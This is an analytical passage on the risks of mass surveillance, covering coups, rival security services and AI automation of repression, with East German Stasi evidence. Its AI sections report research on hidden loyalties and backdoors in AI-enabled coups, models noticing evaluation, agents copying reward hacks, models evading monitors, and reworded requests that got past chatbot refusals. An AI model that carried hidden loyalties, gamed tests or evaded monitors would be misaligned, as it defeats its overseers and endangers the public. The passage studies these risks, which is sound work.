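For example, suppose a month spent looking for plots raises the ruler's chance of survival by one percentage point, and the security chief would lose $10 million if the ruler fell. The month's work is worth $100,000 to the chief. If selling protection to smugglers earns $150,000 a month, the chief will do that instead, and the ruler can get the chief to look for plots again only by making the job worth more than $15 million. A chief who gains political influence also takes something from the ruler, but keeps that influence only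 while the ruler stays in power, and so has more reason to look for plots.

Officials running a mass surveillance system would have many chances to take bribes. A company might pay to read a competitor's messages, and a criminal might pay for a warning or a deleted recording. Superiors would also find neglect hard to prove. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) notes that some officials know better than their superiors which protests they can control, and can use this advantage to defy orders. Similarly, an analyst who missed a weapons plot could claim that nobody could have detected it.

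Spending more might not help. In *Strength in Numbers?*, Dragu and Gieczewski (2024) use a related model to show that higher security spending can accompany a weaker ability to repress when corruption and similar problems get worse. A growing budget is therefore poor evidence that a surveillance system still works.

Giving the security service a share of political power may be the best way to keep it alert, but this is worrying for the public because it is also a step towards entrenchment. Success in the model means that the ruler survives, and a service can protect a ruler very well while paying little attention to people who make pathogens.

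### Dividing the security services

Rulers often respond to the guardianship dilemma by creating several forces that watch one another. In *Dictators and Their Secret Police* (2016), the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens argues that an autocrat who mainly fears a coup tends to divide the security services and recruit from a narrow group of trusted people. Divided services compete, withhold information from one another and know little about groups they don't recruit from, so they rely more on indiscriminate violence. An autocrat who mainly fears the public does better with a unified service that recruits widely, but such a service is also better placed to stage a coup.

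Greitens compares Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. Chiang Kai-shek unified Taiwan's security agencies in the 1950s, and state violence fell as their intelligence improved. Ferdinand Marcos divided the Philippine agencies, and violence rose.

Splitting surveillance among agencies that don't share data could severely weaken the search for weapons. Suppose a plot leaves three clues, such as a purchase, an online search and a rented room, and looks suspicious only to someone who sees all three. A unified service would see them together. If each clue goes at random to one of three separate agencies, the chance that a single agency receives all three is one in nine. Giving every agency all the data would solve this, but then three organisations could blackmail the government.

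Coups seem less likely to succeed against rulers who "counterbalance" their armies with presidential guards, militarised police and other forces outside military command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, a feature on the work of the political scientist Erica De Bruin. Her data on security forces in 110 countries show no similar fall in the number of attempts, and an attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force. Officers may resent the money and status the new force receives, and they have a reason to act before it becomes strong.

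Counterbalancing worked in Syria. The country had a long series of coups up to 1970, when Hafez al-Assad took power. No coup succeeded over the next 54 years, while several intelligence agencies watched one another. In Ghana, by contrast, the army officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 resented the better-equipped presidential guard. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir turned militias into the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from the army. Their commander helped the army remove Bashir in 2019, and the Rapid Support Forces and the army went to war in 2023.

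Comparisons between countries probably understate how well counterbalancing works, because rulers who expect a coup are the most likely to use it. That could explain why these comparisons don't show fewer coup attempts against rulers who counterbalance. It doesn't easily explain why a smaller share of those attempts succeed, since rulers in serious danger should be overthrown more often, so the protective effect is probably real.

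Rival services might still fail to lower the risk of capture. If a single service attempts a takeover in 1% of years and succeeds 54% of the time, the average in the Cline Center's data, the yearly risk of capture is 0.54%. With three services that each attempt takeovers at the same rate, the risk falls only if rivalry cuts the success rate below 18%. Failed attempts would also become more common, and a failed attempt can start a war or give a frightened ruler a reason to abolish the remaining safeguards.

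### A service that watches everyone in power

The monitoring service in a full preventive surveillance regime would hold recordings of every politician, judge and general. Rulers already use digital tools to monitor their own officials. Frantz and colleagues cite research showing that China's authorities often leave posts about local corruption uncensored to check how local officials are performing. If everyone wore a recording device, army officers would find it nearly impossible to hide a plot.

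Suppose a coup needs 20 conspirators, and each has a 2% chance of giving the plot away. The plot then stays secret 67% of the time. If monitoring raises each person's chance to 20%, the plot stays secret about 1% of the time. But members of the monitoring service who can switch off or edit their own recordings still have only a 2% chance each of giving it away.

| Origin of the plot | Plots begun | Reach the point of an attempt without monitoring | Reach it with monitoring |
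|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 90 | 60 | 1 |
| Monitoring service | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | 8 |

In this example, monitoring prevents almost nine in ten coup attempts, and the monitoring service is behind most of the remaining ones. To cancel the benefit, the service would have to start roughly ten times as many plots as before. It might well start more, since its leaders would have less competition and a better chance of success, but a tenfold rise is a lot to assume.

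South Korea had a coup of this kind in 1979. On 26 October the director of the Korean Central Intelligence Agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner. General Chun Doo-hwan, who headed the Defense Security Command, took charge of the murder investigation. His command's duties included watching army officers for signs of disloyalty. On 12 December Chun's men arrested the army chief of staff and listened in on the telephone calls of commanders trying to organise resistance. Friends of Chun who commanded troops brought them into Seoul. Chun became president the next year and stayed in office until 1988.

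An official who controls the surveillance files can still lose a power struggle. Lavrentiy Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, took control of the merged police and security ministry when Stalin died in March 1953. His colleagues feared him enough to act together. In June they called him to a meeting in the Kremlin, where army officers arrested him, and he was dead by the end of the year. His colleagues were able to plot against him because they could still talk in private, which they could not have done while wearing surveillance tags that he controlled.

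A surveillance service with damaging information about everyone may not need a coup. J. Edgar Hoover directed the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until his death in 1972, and kept files on the private lives of politicians. President Nixon considered dismissing him in 1971 but decided against it, partly because he feared what Hoover might reveal. In Peru in the 1990s, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, legislators and television owners, and filmed many of them taking the money. Coup statistics leave out what may be the easiest way for a surveillance service to capture a democracy, because Powell and Thyne count only open attempts to remove the head of government.

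Peru also shows how such a service can destroy itself. In September 2000 a television channel broadcast a leaked video, originally recorded for blackmail, that showed Montesinos paying an opposition congressman to change sides. President Alberto Fujimori announced new elections within days, fled to Japan in November, and lost office. A larger archive would give disloyal employees more to leak, unless the service watched its own staff as closely as it watched everyone else.

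### What this means for capture and collapse

In a stable, rich democracy, army coups are already very rare, so monitoring the generals would remove little risk. The monitoring service itself would be a new risk. If 54% of its takeover attempts succeeded, more than one attempt every 540 years or so would push the capture rate above 0.1% a year. That calculation leaves out blackmail, which would make the limit stricter. The capture rate would therefore probably rise unless courts, legislators or technical safeguards restrained the service.

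Under an autocracy, monitoring would mostly help the ruler. Svolik explains that a ruler usually needs allies to govern, and that no independent authority can make the ruler keep promises to them. The allies' only effective protection is the threat to remove the ruler, who has to share power as long as that threat is believable. A ruler who gets away with several power grabs, as Stalin did, can become too strong for any ally to challenge.

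Surveillance that only the ruler controls would make this second outcome more likely, because the allies could no longer plot. Surveillance that all the leading figures could inspect might make it less likely. Svolik argues that committees with regular meetings and formal rules stabilise power-sharing because they let allies see whether the dictator is taking more than the agreed share. But a ruler who could see everyone's recordings while keeping their own private would have little reason to agree to shared access.

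If monitoring had prevented every insider removal in Svolik's data and changed nothing else, 98 of the 303 removals would have remained. For a ruler with a 6% yearly risk of irregular removal, the risk would fall to about 2%, and the average wait for removal would rise from about 17 years to 50. Many rulers would die in office first, and the security service would then be well placed to choose the successor or supply one. Yuri Andropov, who had run the KGB for 15 years, became Soviet leader in 1982 without a coup.

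Preventing coups would lower the collapse rate more than the recovery rate, because regimes overthrown by force are seldom replaced by democracies. Negotiated exits lead to democracy far more often, but negotiations usually begin when a few officials privately admit to one another that the regime should give up power. A security service that recorded those conversations could intervene long before anyone made an offer to the opposition.

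## What changes when machines do the watching and enforcing

Harald Jäger opened the gate at the Berlin Wall because his superiors gave him no useful orders and a crowd was waiting. An automatic gate would have stayed shut until somebody changed its settings. Every surveillance state so far has relied on thousands of people like Jäger, any of whom could refuse an order, carry it out badly or tell outsiders about it. If AI does their work, rulers have fewer people to persuade and pay, but they come to depend on software that nobody fully understands and on the people who build and maintain it.

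### Where people could refuse

A surveillance regime has to collect information, analyse it, decide what to do and sometimes use force. Automation has gone furthest in collection. The Stasi's informers could keep quiet about a friend, but a camera records whoever walks past.

Analysis held governments back for longer. The journalist James Ball worked on the documents that Edward Snowden leaked from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), Ball recalls that the NSA collected far more than it could analyse, and that the one success it could show Congress was catching an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. He argues that language models have removed this limit, so that only policy and budgets now prevent all-pervasive surveillance. His argument is convincing for tracking known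 critics but less so for finding unknown weapon-makers, because false alarms remain a problem however much a government spends.

Automated surveillance would still need far fewer staff. With a daily false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a country the size of East Germany would need about 570 people to review alarms, whereas the Stasi employed 91,000.

Those 570 would still make decisions, and sometimes deciding to do nothing matters a great deal. In September 1983, Soviet computers reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the question of whether military AI could allow this kind of human disobedience. The paper predicts that commanders will replace human operators anyway, because AI is faster and may be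 cheaper. It also suggests, unusually, that countries might gain from insisting that their adversaries keep humans in control.

Physical enforcement is the hardest stage to automate. Drones can already kill, but searching flats, making arrests and guarding prisoners still require people, and no army has replaced its soldiers with machines. The regimes in East Germany and Syria fell partly because people with weapons held back or went home. Machines that could do these jobs would remove that weakness.

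Even partial automation helps rulers. Suppose an illegal order needs the help of 1,000 people, and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. The chance that at least one of them does is 99%. If software cuts the number to 20, and each person is still as likely to expose the order, the chance falls to 10%.

### Coups with fewer people

The most detailed account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. The paper describes three ways AI could help one person or a small group take over a country, including an established democracy.

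The first is to replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to whoever runs the institution. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and engineers might train them to follow both the law and that person without specifying which takes priority. The conflict would become apparent only when that person gave an illegal order. Forethought expects safeguards to be weakest in a war or other emergency, when there is pressure to deploy quickly.

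The second is a hidden loyalty, where a system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for someone else. Forethought worries most about executives at AI companies. Once AI does most of the work of developing AI, an executive could tell one generation of systems to build the loyalty into the next, and no other employee would need to know. Researchers have already trained demonstration models that conceal their real goals until a certain condition is met. In 2025, Forethought considered these models crude and easy to discover, but expected later versions to be much harder to find.

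A hidden loyalty in surveillance software might consist only of never raising an alarm about ten particular people. That would protect a conspiracy without the software doing anything visibly wrong. Auditors who checked the records of a random 2% of the population would have only an 18% chance of including at least one of the ten, and would then still have to notice that an alarm was missing.

The third is exclusive access. If a few officials had much better AI than everyone else, they could use it to plan a takeover, find legal loopholes or break into military systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a cyber-attack on an automated army is especially attractive because the attacker can take control of the weapons as well as disable them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and plotters hack it to tell them all that the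 coup already has broad support. Officers mostly try to join the winning side, so this message could be enough to create that support.

Most of these scenarios require AI that is better than the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and several require robots that can fully replace soldiers. A surveillance service could use the first two methods with much less capable technology, because the software would only have to sort recordings and alarms in favour of the person who controlled it.

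### The proposed safeguards

Forethought proposes rules for AI systems, technical measures to enforce them, and a wider distribution of control. Developers would train systems to obey the law and to refuse to help insert hidden loyalties into AI models. Independent auditors would examine the models and their training data, and companies would log how their own staff, including senior executives, use the most powerful systems. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no one person could command enough of it to stage a coup. Legislators and oversight bodies would also get access to capable AI, so that the executive branch couldn't outthink them.

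Requiring AI systems to obey the law is a weak safeguard against rulers who can change the law, and Forethought admits that it is unclear what a system should do when two authorities disagree about what is legal. Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that the whole army has a hidden loyalty, but more likely that part of it does. If each of three suppliers independently has a 2% chance of delivering systems with a hidden loyalty, the chance that all three do is less than one in 100,000, but the chance that at least one does is almost 6%, compared with 2% for a single supplier. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a third of an automated army could be enough to seize power. The safeguard works only if the other two-thirds would fight back or could credibly threaten to, and that would bring back the risk of civil war that comes with rival security forces.

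Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It hopes the safeguards would still help, because some leaders might seize power only if they had an easy opportunity, and because other powerful people would resist losing their own access. That hope is plausible for a company executive whose board is watching, but less reassuring for the head of a surveillance service, who would have an easy opportunity every day.

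### A supplier's refusal

Companies that supply AI might refuse to let a government misuse it, and a dispute in the United States has tested this. In February 2026, Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that the Pentagon wanted four leading AI companies to allow use of their AI for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon denied wanting either, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, but threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk" if it did not agree.

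It then did so, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, according to the newsletter Memorandum, OpenAI announced an agreement to put models on the military's classified network, though its chief executive said OpenAI had the same red lines.

In August a federal judge found that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The speech it punished was constitutionally protected (Guariglia 2026, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*). But the Pentagon can still choose another supplier (Popular AI 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

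A company can refuse to supply the government and survive, at least where courts are independent, but its refusal doesn't stop the government from getting the technology elsewhere. A supplier also loses most of its influence once it has delivered the product. In a court filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic said it had no visibility into its models after the Pentagon deployed them, and no "kill switch".

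### Whether the software would refuse

The AI itself might refuse to help with surveillance, since developers already train chatbots to turn down harmful requests. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) tested the free public version of ChatGPT with 110 requests for surveillance help between March and May 2026. It gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests in plain language and 40 of the 55 worded to get around refusals, or 73 in total.

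ChatGPT helped most with requests that combined several kinds of surveillance, such as designing a social credit system (11 of 12), followed by planning infrastructure such as camera networks (12 of 15). It helped least with disinformation and censorship (8 of 18). It sometimes declined in words but still gave working code or described how such a system would operate.

These rates come from one set of requests, each made once, so we can infer little from them about how ChatGPT responds to surveillance requests in general. Some requests were for things a city might lawfully buy, so refusing would not always have been right. Still, the study is good evidence that refusals by consumer chatbots are not much of an obstacle. They would matter even less to a state, which could train its own model or modify a freely available one.

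Software also differs from human guards in that copies of one model tend to behave alike. Jäger's decision did not depend on what guards elsewhere thought, and a government that wanted reliable guards at every crossing would have had to win over each of them. If a model refuses to fire on a crowd, every copy may refuse at once, which would be a stronger check than any army has provided. But if the model is willing to fire, every copy may do so. The ruler may also be able to find this out in advance by testing the model, and can retrain or replace one that would refuse.

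Those tests might mislead the ruler, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently when the order is real. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines new models before release. According to a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs of one test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation. This is a problem for safety researchers, and it would also be one for a dictator who wanted to know whether the drones would obey.

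### Monitors that fail together

Extra checks catch more mistakes only if the checkers make different ones. Suppose three AI systems examine every recording and each misses 5% of plotters. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss about one plotter in 8,000. Now suppose all three share a blind spot covering 4% of plotters. Each still misses 5% overall, but about 320 plotters in 8,000 get through, and adding a fourth or fifth system with the same blind spot would hardly help.

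Besides sharing blind spots, models can pick up bad habits from one another. Vaid (2026) found this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could break its instructions by writing code that passed.

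In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents still copied cheats when a reviewer caught them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

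A surveillance network could create a similar incentive for its software. When one alarm in a thousand is real, a program that dismisses every alarm is right 99.9% of the time. Managers who scored programs on accuracy would therefore reward one that dismissed alarms without checking them. If programs could read one another's closed cases, the behavior might spread through the whole network.

Vaid's percentages may not carry over directly to surveillance. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Honest code could never pass the faulty test, whereas an honest reviewer of alarms would usually get a good score. Cheating did not reappear when the networks moved on to a second problem. Warnings from honest agents cut cheating in the networks from 30% to 12%, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw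 an accepted cheat. The choice of model could therefore matter more than the number of monitors.

The usual remedy for unreliable AI is to have another AI watch it, but several of the properties that make this work are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. In a simulated test, recent models also evaded a monitor more often than earlier ones. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

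These tests gave AI agents long tasks, in some cases with safeguards switched off or with deliberately weak barriers. Much of a state network would be simpler software that labels camera footage and has no opportunity to plan. The findings apply more directly to the agents that would replace human officers in reviewing alarms, sending police and checking other agents. The tests don't give a failure rate for such a network, but they are a strong reason to doubt that layers of AI could replace people who understand the system and have no stake in its reputation, especially since a secretive state would let few outsiders test it.

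### Whether dictators would become less secure

In *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), the legal scholar Scott Veitch argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure. He uses "a-legality" for power that the law cannot classify as either legal or illegal. In his view, autonomous AI is escaping the control of every kind of state, and dictatorships are particularly vulnerable. A dictator can't frighten or imprison AI agents, which can cross borders and have no real loyalty to a nation or party. These agents also make workers redundant, which leaves the regime with more disaffected citizens while it depends on economic growth for support.

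The point about borders is the strongest. A network that holds recordings of everyone would be an obvious target for foreign hackers, who might blind it or turn it against its owners. The points about punishment and loyalty are weaker, because a ruler doesn't need to punish software that engineers can retrain or delete, and simulated loyalty would work as well as real loyalty if it reliably produced obedience. AISI's tests raise the question of whether it would, but a dictator who fears punishing an honest general has no better way to judge reliability.

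Workers replaced by machines might well be angry, but they would also have less power. A general strike threatens a government that needs the strikers' labour and taxes. Forethought fears that a government could ignore both strikes and voters if it could replace workers and raise its revenue from AI companies. Veitch's argument is theoretical and includes no data on how regimes with more AI have fared. Veitch makes a good case that rulers could lose control of their machines, but that would not necessarily return control to the public.

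### The people rulers would still need

Even a highly automated system would need people to repair equipment, supply electricity, make chips and maintain software. These workers could check the rulers' power only if they could stop work together, if the rulers felt the loss before finding replacements, and if the stoppage did not harm the public more than the rulers.

| People | How soon a stoppage would hurt the rulers | How hard they are to replace | Value as a check |
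|---|---|---|---|
| Repair crews | Weeks or months | Easy one at a time, hard all at once | Weak |
| Power and data-centre staff | Minutes to days | Moderately hard | Strong but brief |
| Chip makers | Years | Very hard | Slow, and mostly in foreign hands |
| Engineers who control the models | Hours to weeks | Hard now, probably easier later | Strongest, but very few people |

The system would need many repair workers. If 50 million people wore Bostrom's freedom tags and 5% of the tags broke each year, crews would have to replace almost 7,000 a day. A strike would slowly open gaps in the network. But the rulers could send the remaining crews to the capital first, so the search for weapons would probably suffer long before the rulers' own security did.

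A power cut would work much faster. If software processed 100 tokens a second for each of 50 million people and used a tenth of a joule per token, it would need 500 megawatts, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. The figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but a few sites might be enough to do the analysis for a whole country. Their staff could shut it down within minutes. Rulers would expect this and give the sites their own generators and loyal guards.

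Chips are the hardest part to replace. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a single Dutch company builds the machines needed to print the finest circuits. Foreign governments could therefore refuse to supply an entrenched regime, but this would work slowly because existing chips would keep running. If 10% failed each year and the regime could replace none of them, 59% would still work after five years, and more efficient software might make up for the loss. Surveillance also doesn't need the newest chips, so a country with an older chip industry could keep its system running much longer.

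Engineers have the most immediate power, because they can see what the models do and can change or disable them. An engineer who finds a hidden list of politicians to watch could tell a court or a newspaper. The same access would let engineers make the models serve them instead, so the ruler would face the guardianship dilemma again, with programmers in place of palace guards. Independent engineers with a legal right to inspect the system and report abuse could check it while it is still accountable. Once a ruler has captured the system, they would be a weak check, because there would be few of them and the ruler could choose each one for loyalty, pay them lavishly and record everything they did.

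## What repression does to information, trust and growth

Even a ruler with loyal engineers and software that works as intended could slowly lose power. People who fear the state tell its officials less and trust one another less. They may also invent less, and a few may come to hate everyone around them. This harm builds up over decades, but it falls mostly on ordinary citizens, so it can be enormous without endangering the ruler.

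### The dictator's dilemma

On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who had led Romania since 1965, spoke to a huge crowd that the Communist Party had assembled in Bucharest to show support. People began to jeer on live television. He had apparently expected applause, even though he had one of the most feared secret police forces in Europe. He fled by helicopter the next day, and a firing squad shot him on 25 December.

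The economist Ronald Wintrobe called the underlying problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). The more power rulers have to punish critics, the more reason people have to hide their dislike, and the less the rulers know about their own support. Governing by fear alone is therefore risky. In his account, dictators also buy loyalty, but they overpay because they cannot tell real supporters from pretenders.

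Suppose half the public supports the ruler, and 90% of opponents would admit their opposition to a pollster. A poll then shows 55% support. If real support drops to 30%, the poll drops to 37%, which is a clear warning. Now suppose only 10% of opponents dare to admit it. The same loss of support moves the poll from 95% to 93%, which is within the margin of error for comparing two polls of 1,000 people. If fear also grew, so that only 5% would admit it, the poll would rise to 96.5% even though real support had fallen by 20 points.

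Fear distorts stated opinion more in some countries than in others. In the World Values Survey, people in most autocracies don't decline to answer questions about the government unusually often, but people in China do.

Officials also hide things from their superiors. *Juking the Stats*, an article on information problems in China, explains that a government can save money on audits by judging local officials on economic figures, but this gives those officials a reason to falsify the figures. In the worst case, under Mao, officials reported a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and the state collected grain as if the reports were true. Tens of millions of people starved, yet the Communist Party stayed in power.

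The head of a monitoring station would also be tempted to hide bad news. If previous heads lost their jobs for reporting that the software had missed a whole class of laboratories, the next one would probably keep quiet, and the ruler might not learn about the gap until an attack.

### Software trained on frightened people

In a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued that AI could make this problem worse through feedback loops. The software learns from the state's records, and its advice then shapes the next set of records. Suppose two towns have equal numbers of illegal laboratories, but prejudiced police conduct 60 of every 100 searches in the first town. If one search in ten succeeds, they find six laboratories there and four in the second town. Software trained on those results will rate the first town as more dangerous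 and keep sending more police there, so later records will contain the same bias.

In a 2023 Crooked Timber post, *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell later conceded that the essay had made "plausibility claims". He also recommended work by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student, who had independently made a similar argument and tested it.

Yang's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), describes a trade-off between repression and information. People who expect punishment change what they write, so the text the state collects reveals less about them, and AI trained on it performs worse. Yang tested this on censorship in China and found that the AI was less accurate where there had already been more censorship and repression. Its accuracy fell further in crises, when people started to write what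 they really thought. Yang's later paper, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, calls this the authoritarian data problem.

If loyal and disloyal citizens post the same patriotic slogans, collecting more posts doesn't help tell them apart. Yang says in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms and more computing power wouldn't be enough to solve the problem either.

A repressive government may, however, escape part of the information problem it created at home by using data from freer countries. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that text from democracies gives such governments valuable information for their AI, presumably because it contains the opinions that their own citizens leave out. Censored text also flows the other way, into AI that companies develop in democracies.

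Repression can also alternate between tightening and abrupt loosening, a cycle that Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) call "threshold whiplash" in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. They argue that rulers can't settle on a good balance between false alarms and missed threats because punishing harmless people provokes a backlash, and they give China as an example. People would presumably also learn what to hide from each round of tightening, which would leave the software with worse data for the next.

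### What sensors can and can't replace

These arguments apply best to text. China's system also draws on biometric databases, phone tracking and payment records, as Carrozza and colleagues describe, and none of these depends on people giving honest opinions. Facial recognition, for example, reduced local unrest in China. A camera on Bostrom's freedom tag would show someone growing bacteria in a spare room, whatever that person had posted about the government. The data problem therefore threatens a ruler's knowledge of public support more than it threatens a search for weapons.

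Sensors don't solve the second problem completely either. People can change what they do as well as what they say, by leaving a phone at home, paying in cash or getting a job in a laboratory, where equipment that would look suspicious elsewhere seems normal. In a full system with tags on everyone, the first two tricks would fail, but the third might still work.

Police also depend on people who know the attacker. In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Gill, Horgan and Deckert studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that 64% had told family or friends they intended to act. If family or friends reported half of those cases, police would learn of 32% of the plots, but only about 6% if they reported a tenth.

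Fear could easily cause a drop like that. The Stasi often punished the relatives of dissidents, so a mother who suspected her son would have had good reason to say nothing. A state that wants a mother like her to call must convince her that it will treat the rest of the family fairly, and perhaps her son too.

### Trust and income after the Stasi

The best measurements of what surveillance does to a society come from East Germany. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared places with many Stasi informers in the 1980s to places with fewer, and followed their residents after reunification.

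The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already restless or prosperous, so a simple comparison of counties would mislead. In the raw data, people in counties with more informers trusted strangers slightly more. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. The central government in Berlin made nearly all policy, but each Stasi district office decided how to watch its own territory, and some recruited far more informers than others. Two neighbouring counties could thus be alike in most ways and still have very different numbers of informers.

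The method had three steps:

1. Lichter and colleagues paired neighbouring counties across district borders and compared people only within each pair.
2. They predicted each county's informer density from the average in the rest of its district, so that the result would reflect the district office's policy and not local conditions.
3. They assigned survey respondents to the county where they had lived in 1989, even if they later moved.

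The study also checked whether informer density in the 1980s was related to religion, voting, unemployment or self-employment in the same counties in the 1920s and 1930s. It was not, which suggests that the paired counties did not already differ in these ways before the Stasi existed.

The average county had 3.8 active informers per 1,000 residents. The table shows the estimated effect of adding about 1.4 informers per 1,000, which is one standard deviation.

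| Outcome after reunification | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Trust in strangers | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Interest in politics | 0.26 standard deviations lower |
| Intention to vote | 4.5 percentage points lower |
| Time spent unemployed | 1.4 percentage points higher |
| Chance of becoming self-employed | 1.6 percentage points lower |
| Monthly income of people in work | €84 lower, or about 5% |
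| Years of education | 0.28 fewer |

The effect on trust is small for any one person, but the losses in income and education are substantial. Shorter education could account for about half the loss of income. The political effects appeared immediately after reunification, which suggests that the damage came from living under surveillance rather than from later revelations about it. The economic effects followed in the mid-1990s and lasted into the late 2000s. The effects were smaller for people born from 1974 onwards, who had spent only part of their childhood under the regime. The 2021 journal version also finds a lasting loss of trust.

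Lichter and colleagues calculate that without the Stasi, East German wages after reunification would have been about 17% higher, closing up to half of the gap with the West. This estimate is much less certain than the figures in the table because it assumes that the effect continues in a straight line down to zero informers. There are no data to check that assumption, since even the county with the fewest informers had more than one per 1,000 residents.

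The evidence on population is mixed. In the 2016 version of the study, one standard deviation more informers reduced a county's population by 1.2% in 1989, when the average county lost 1.5%. In the 2019 version, informers had no significant effect on whether people moved away. The two results may be partly compatible, because the later version used a survey that began in June 1990 and missed everyone who had already fled. The survey's start date doesn't explain why the earlier version found faster population decline after 2000. The 2016 version also found that people had 0.4 fewer close friends where there were more informers, a drop of about 10%.

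Cameras might harm friendships less than informers did, because informers were often friends or colleagues. In 2016 Lichter and colleagues thought the effects of surveillance seemed independent of the technology. By 2019 they were more cautious and expected electronic surveillance to matter less for trust between friends, though it could still reduce trust in institutions. A preventive surveillance regime that paid neighbours for tips would again damage trust between people who know each other.

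The study gives no evidence that any of these losses helped to overthrow the East German regime. A dictator benefits when people take little interest in politics, but this is a problem for the democracy that follows, because citizens who don't vote or follow politics are less likely to notice a new government dismantling the courts. Heavy surveillance could therefore raise the capture rate even after a country has recovered.

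### Chilling effects

People may avoid legal activities because they think someone is watching, which lawyers call a chilling effect. The best-known attempt to measure one is *Chilling Effects* (2016), by the legal scholar Jon Penney, which used Wikipedia traffic from before and after June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents about NSA surveillance. Penney chose 48 articles on topics that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He compared the trend in their total monthly views before the disclosures with the trend after them, using data from January 2012 to August 2014 that covered over 81 million views.

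Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall in traffic at nearly 30% in its summary, *Chilling Effects* (2016). Motherboard's *Snowden's Surveillance Leaks Made People Less Likely to Read About Surveillance* reports a 20% fall. A comparison group of articles about US security forces lost far fewer readers, according to The Quint.

Penney's data covered only desktop computers while readers were moving to phones, as The Signpost's *Recent research* (2017) noted. The statistician Alan Salzberg raised a more serious objection for the Justice Department after Wikipedia's parent organisation sued the NSA and used Penney's analysis as evidence. His *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) argued that views had peaked in April 2013 and were already falling in May, before the public had heard of Snowden. The Boston Marathon bombing that April could explain the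 peak. Salzberg also found no long-term decline in data up to 2018, even after correcting for mobile readers.

Salzberg was working for the side that had an interest in showing there was no effect. But the objection about timing is hard to answer, because the April peak is visible in Penney's own graphs. It now looks doubtful that the disclosures caused a sudden fall of 20% or 30%.

A smaller effect is more believable. In a separate 2015 study of Google searches, Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government (The Intercept, 2016). The Quint reports that sensitive searches fell by 5%.

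These were reactions to news stories in a country where reading an encyclopedia was legal and almost never had consequences. A preventive surveillance regime would send officers to some people's doors by mistake, and scientists whose work resembles weapon-making would be among those with most to fear. Someone developing a vaccine has to read about dangerous pathogens, order samples and grow them. If a few such scientists switched to a safer subject, the country would lose some of the people it needed for its defence.

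### Keeping up with new threats

There is little direct evidence that surveillance reduces innovation. IZA's *The long shadow of Stasi spying*, a summary of the 2015 version of the East German study, reports significantly fewer patents per resident in counties with more informers. Patents are not among the main outcomes in the 2019 version, though the losses in education and self-employment point in the same direction.

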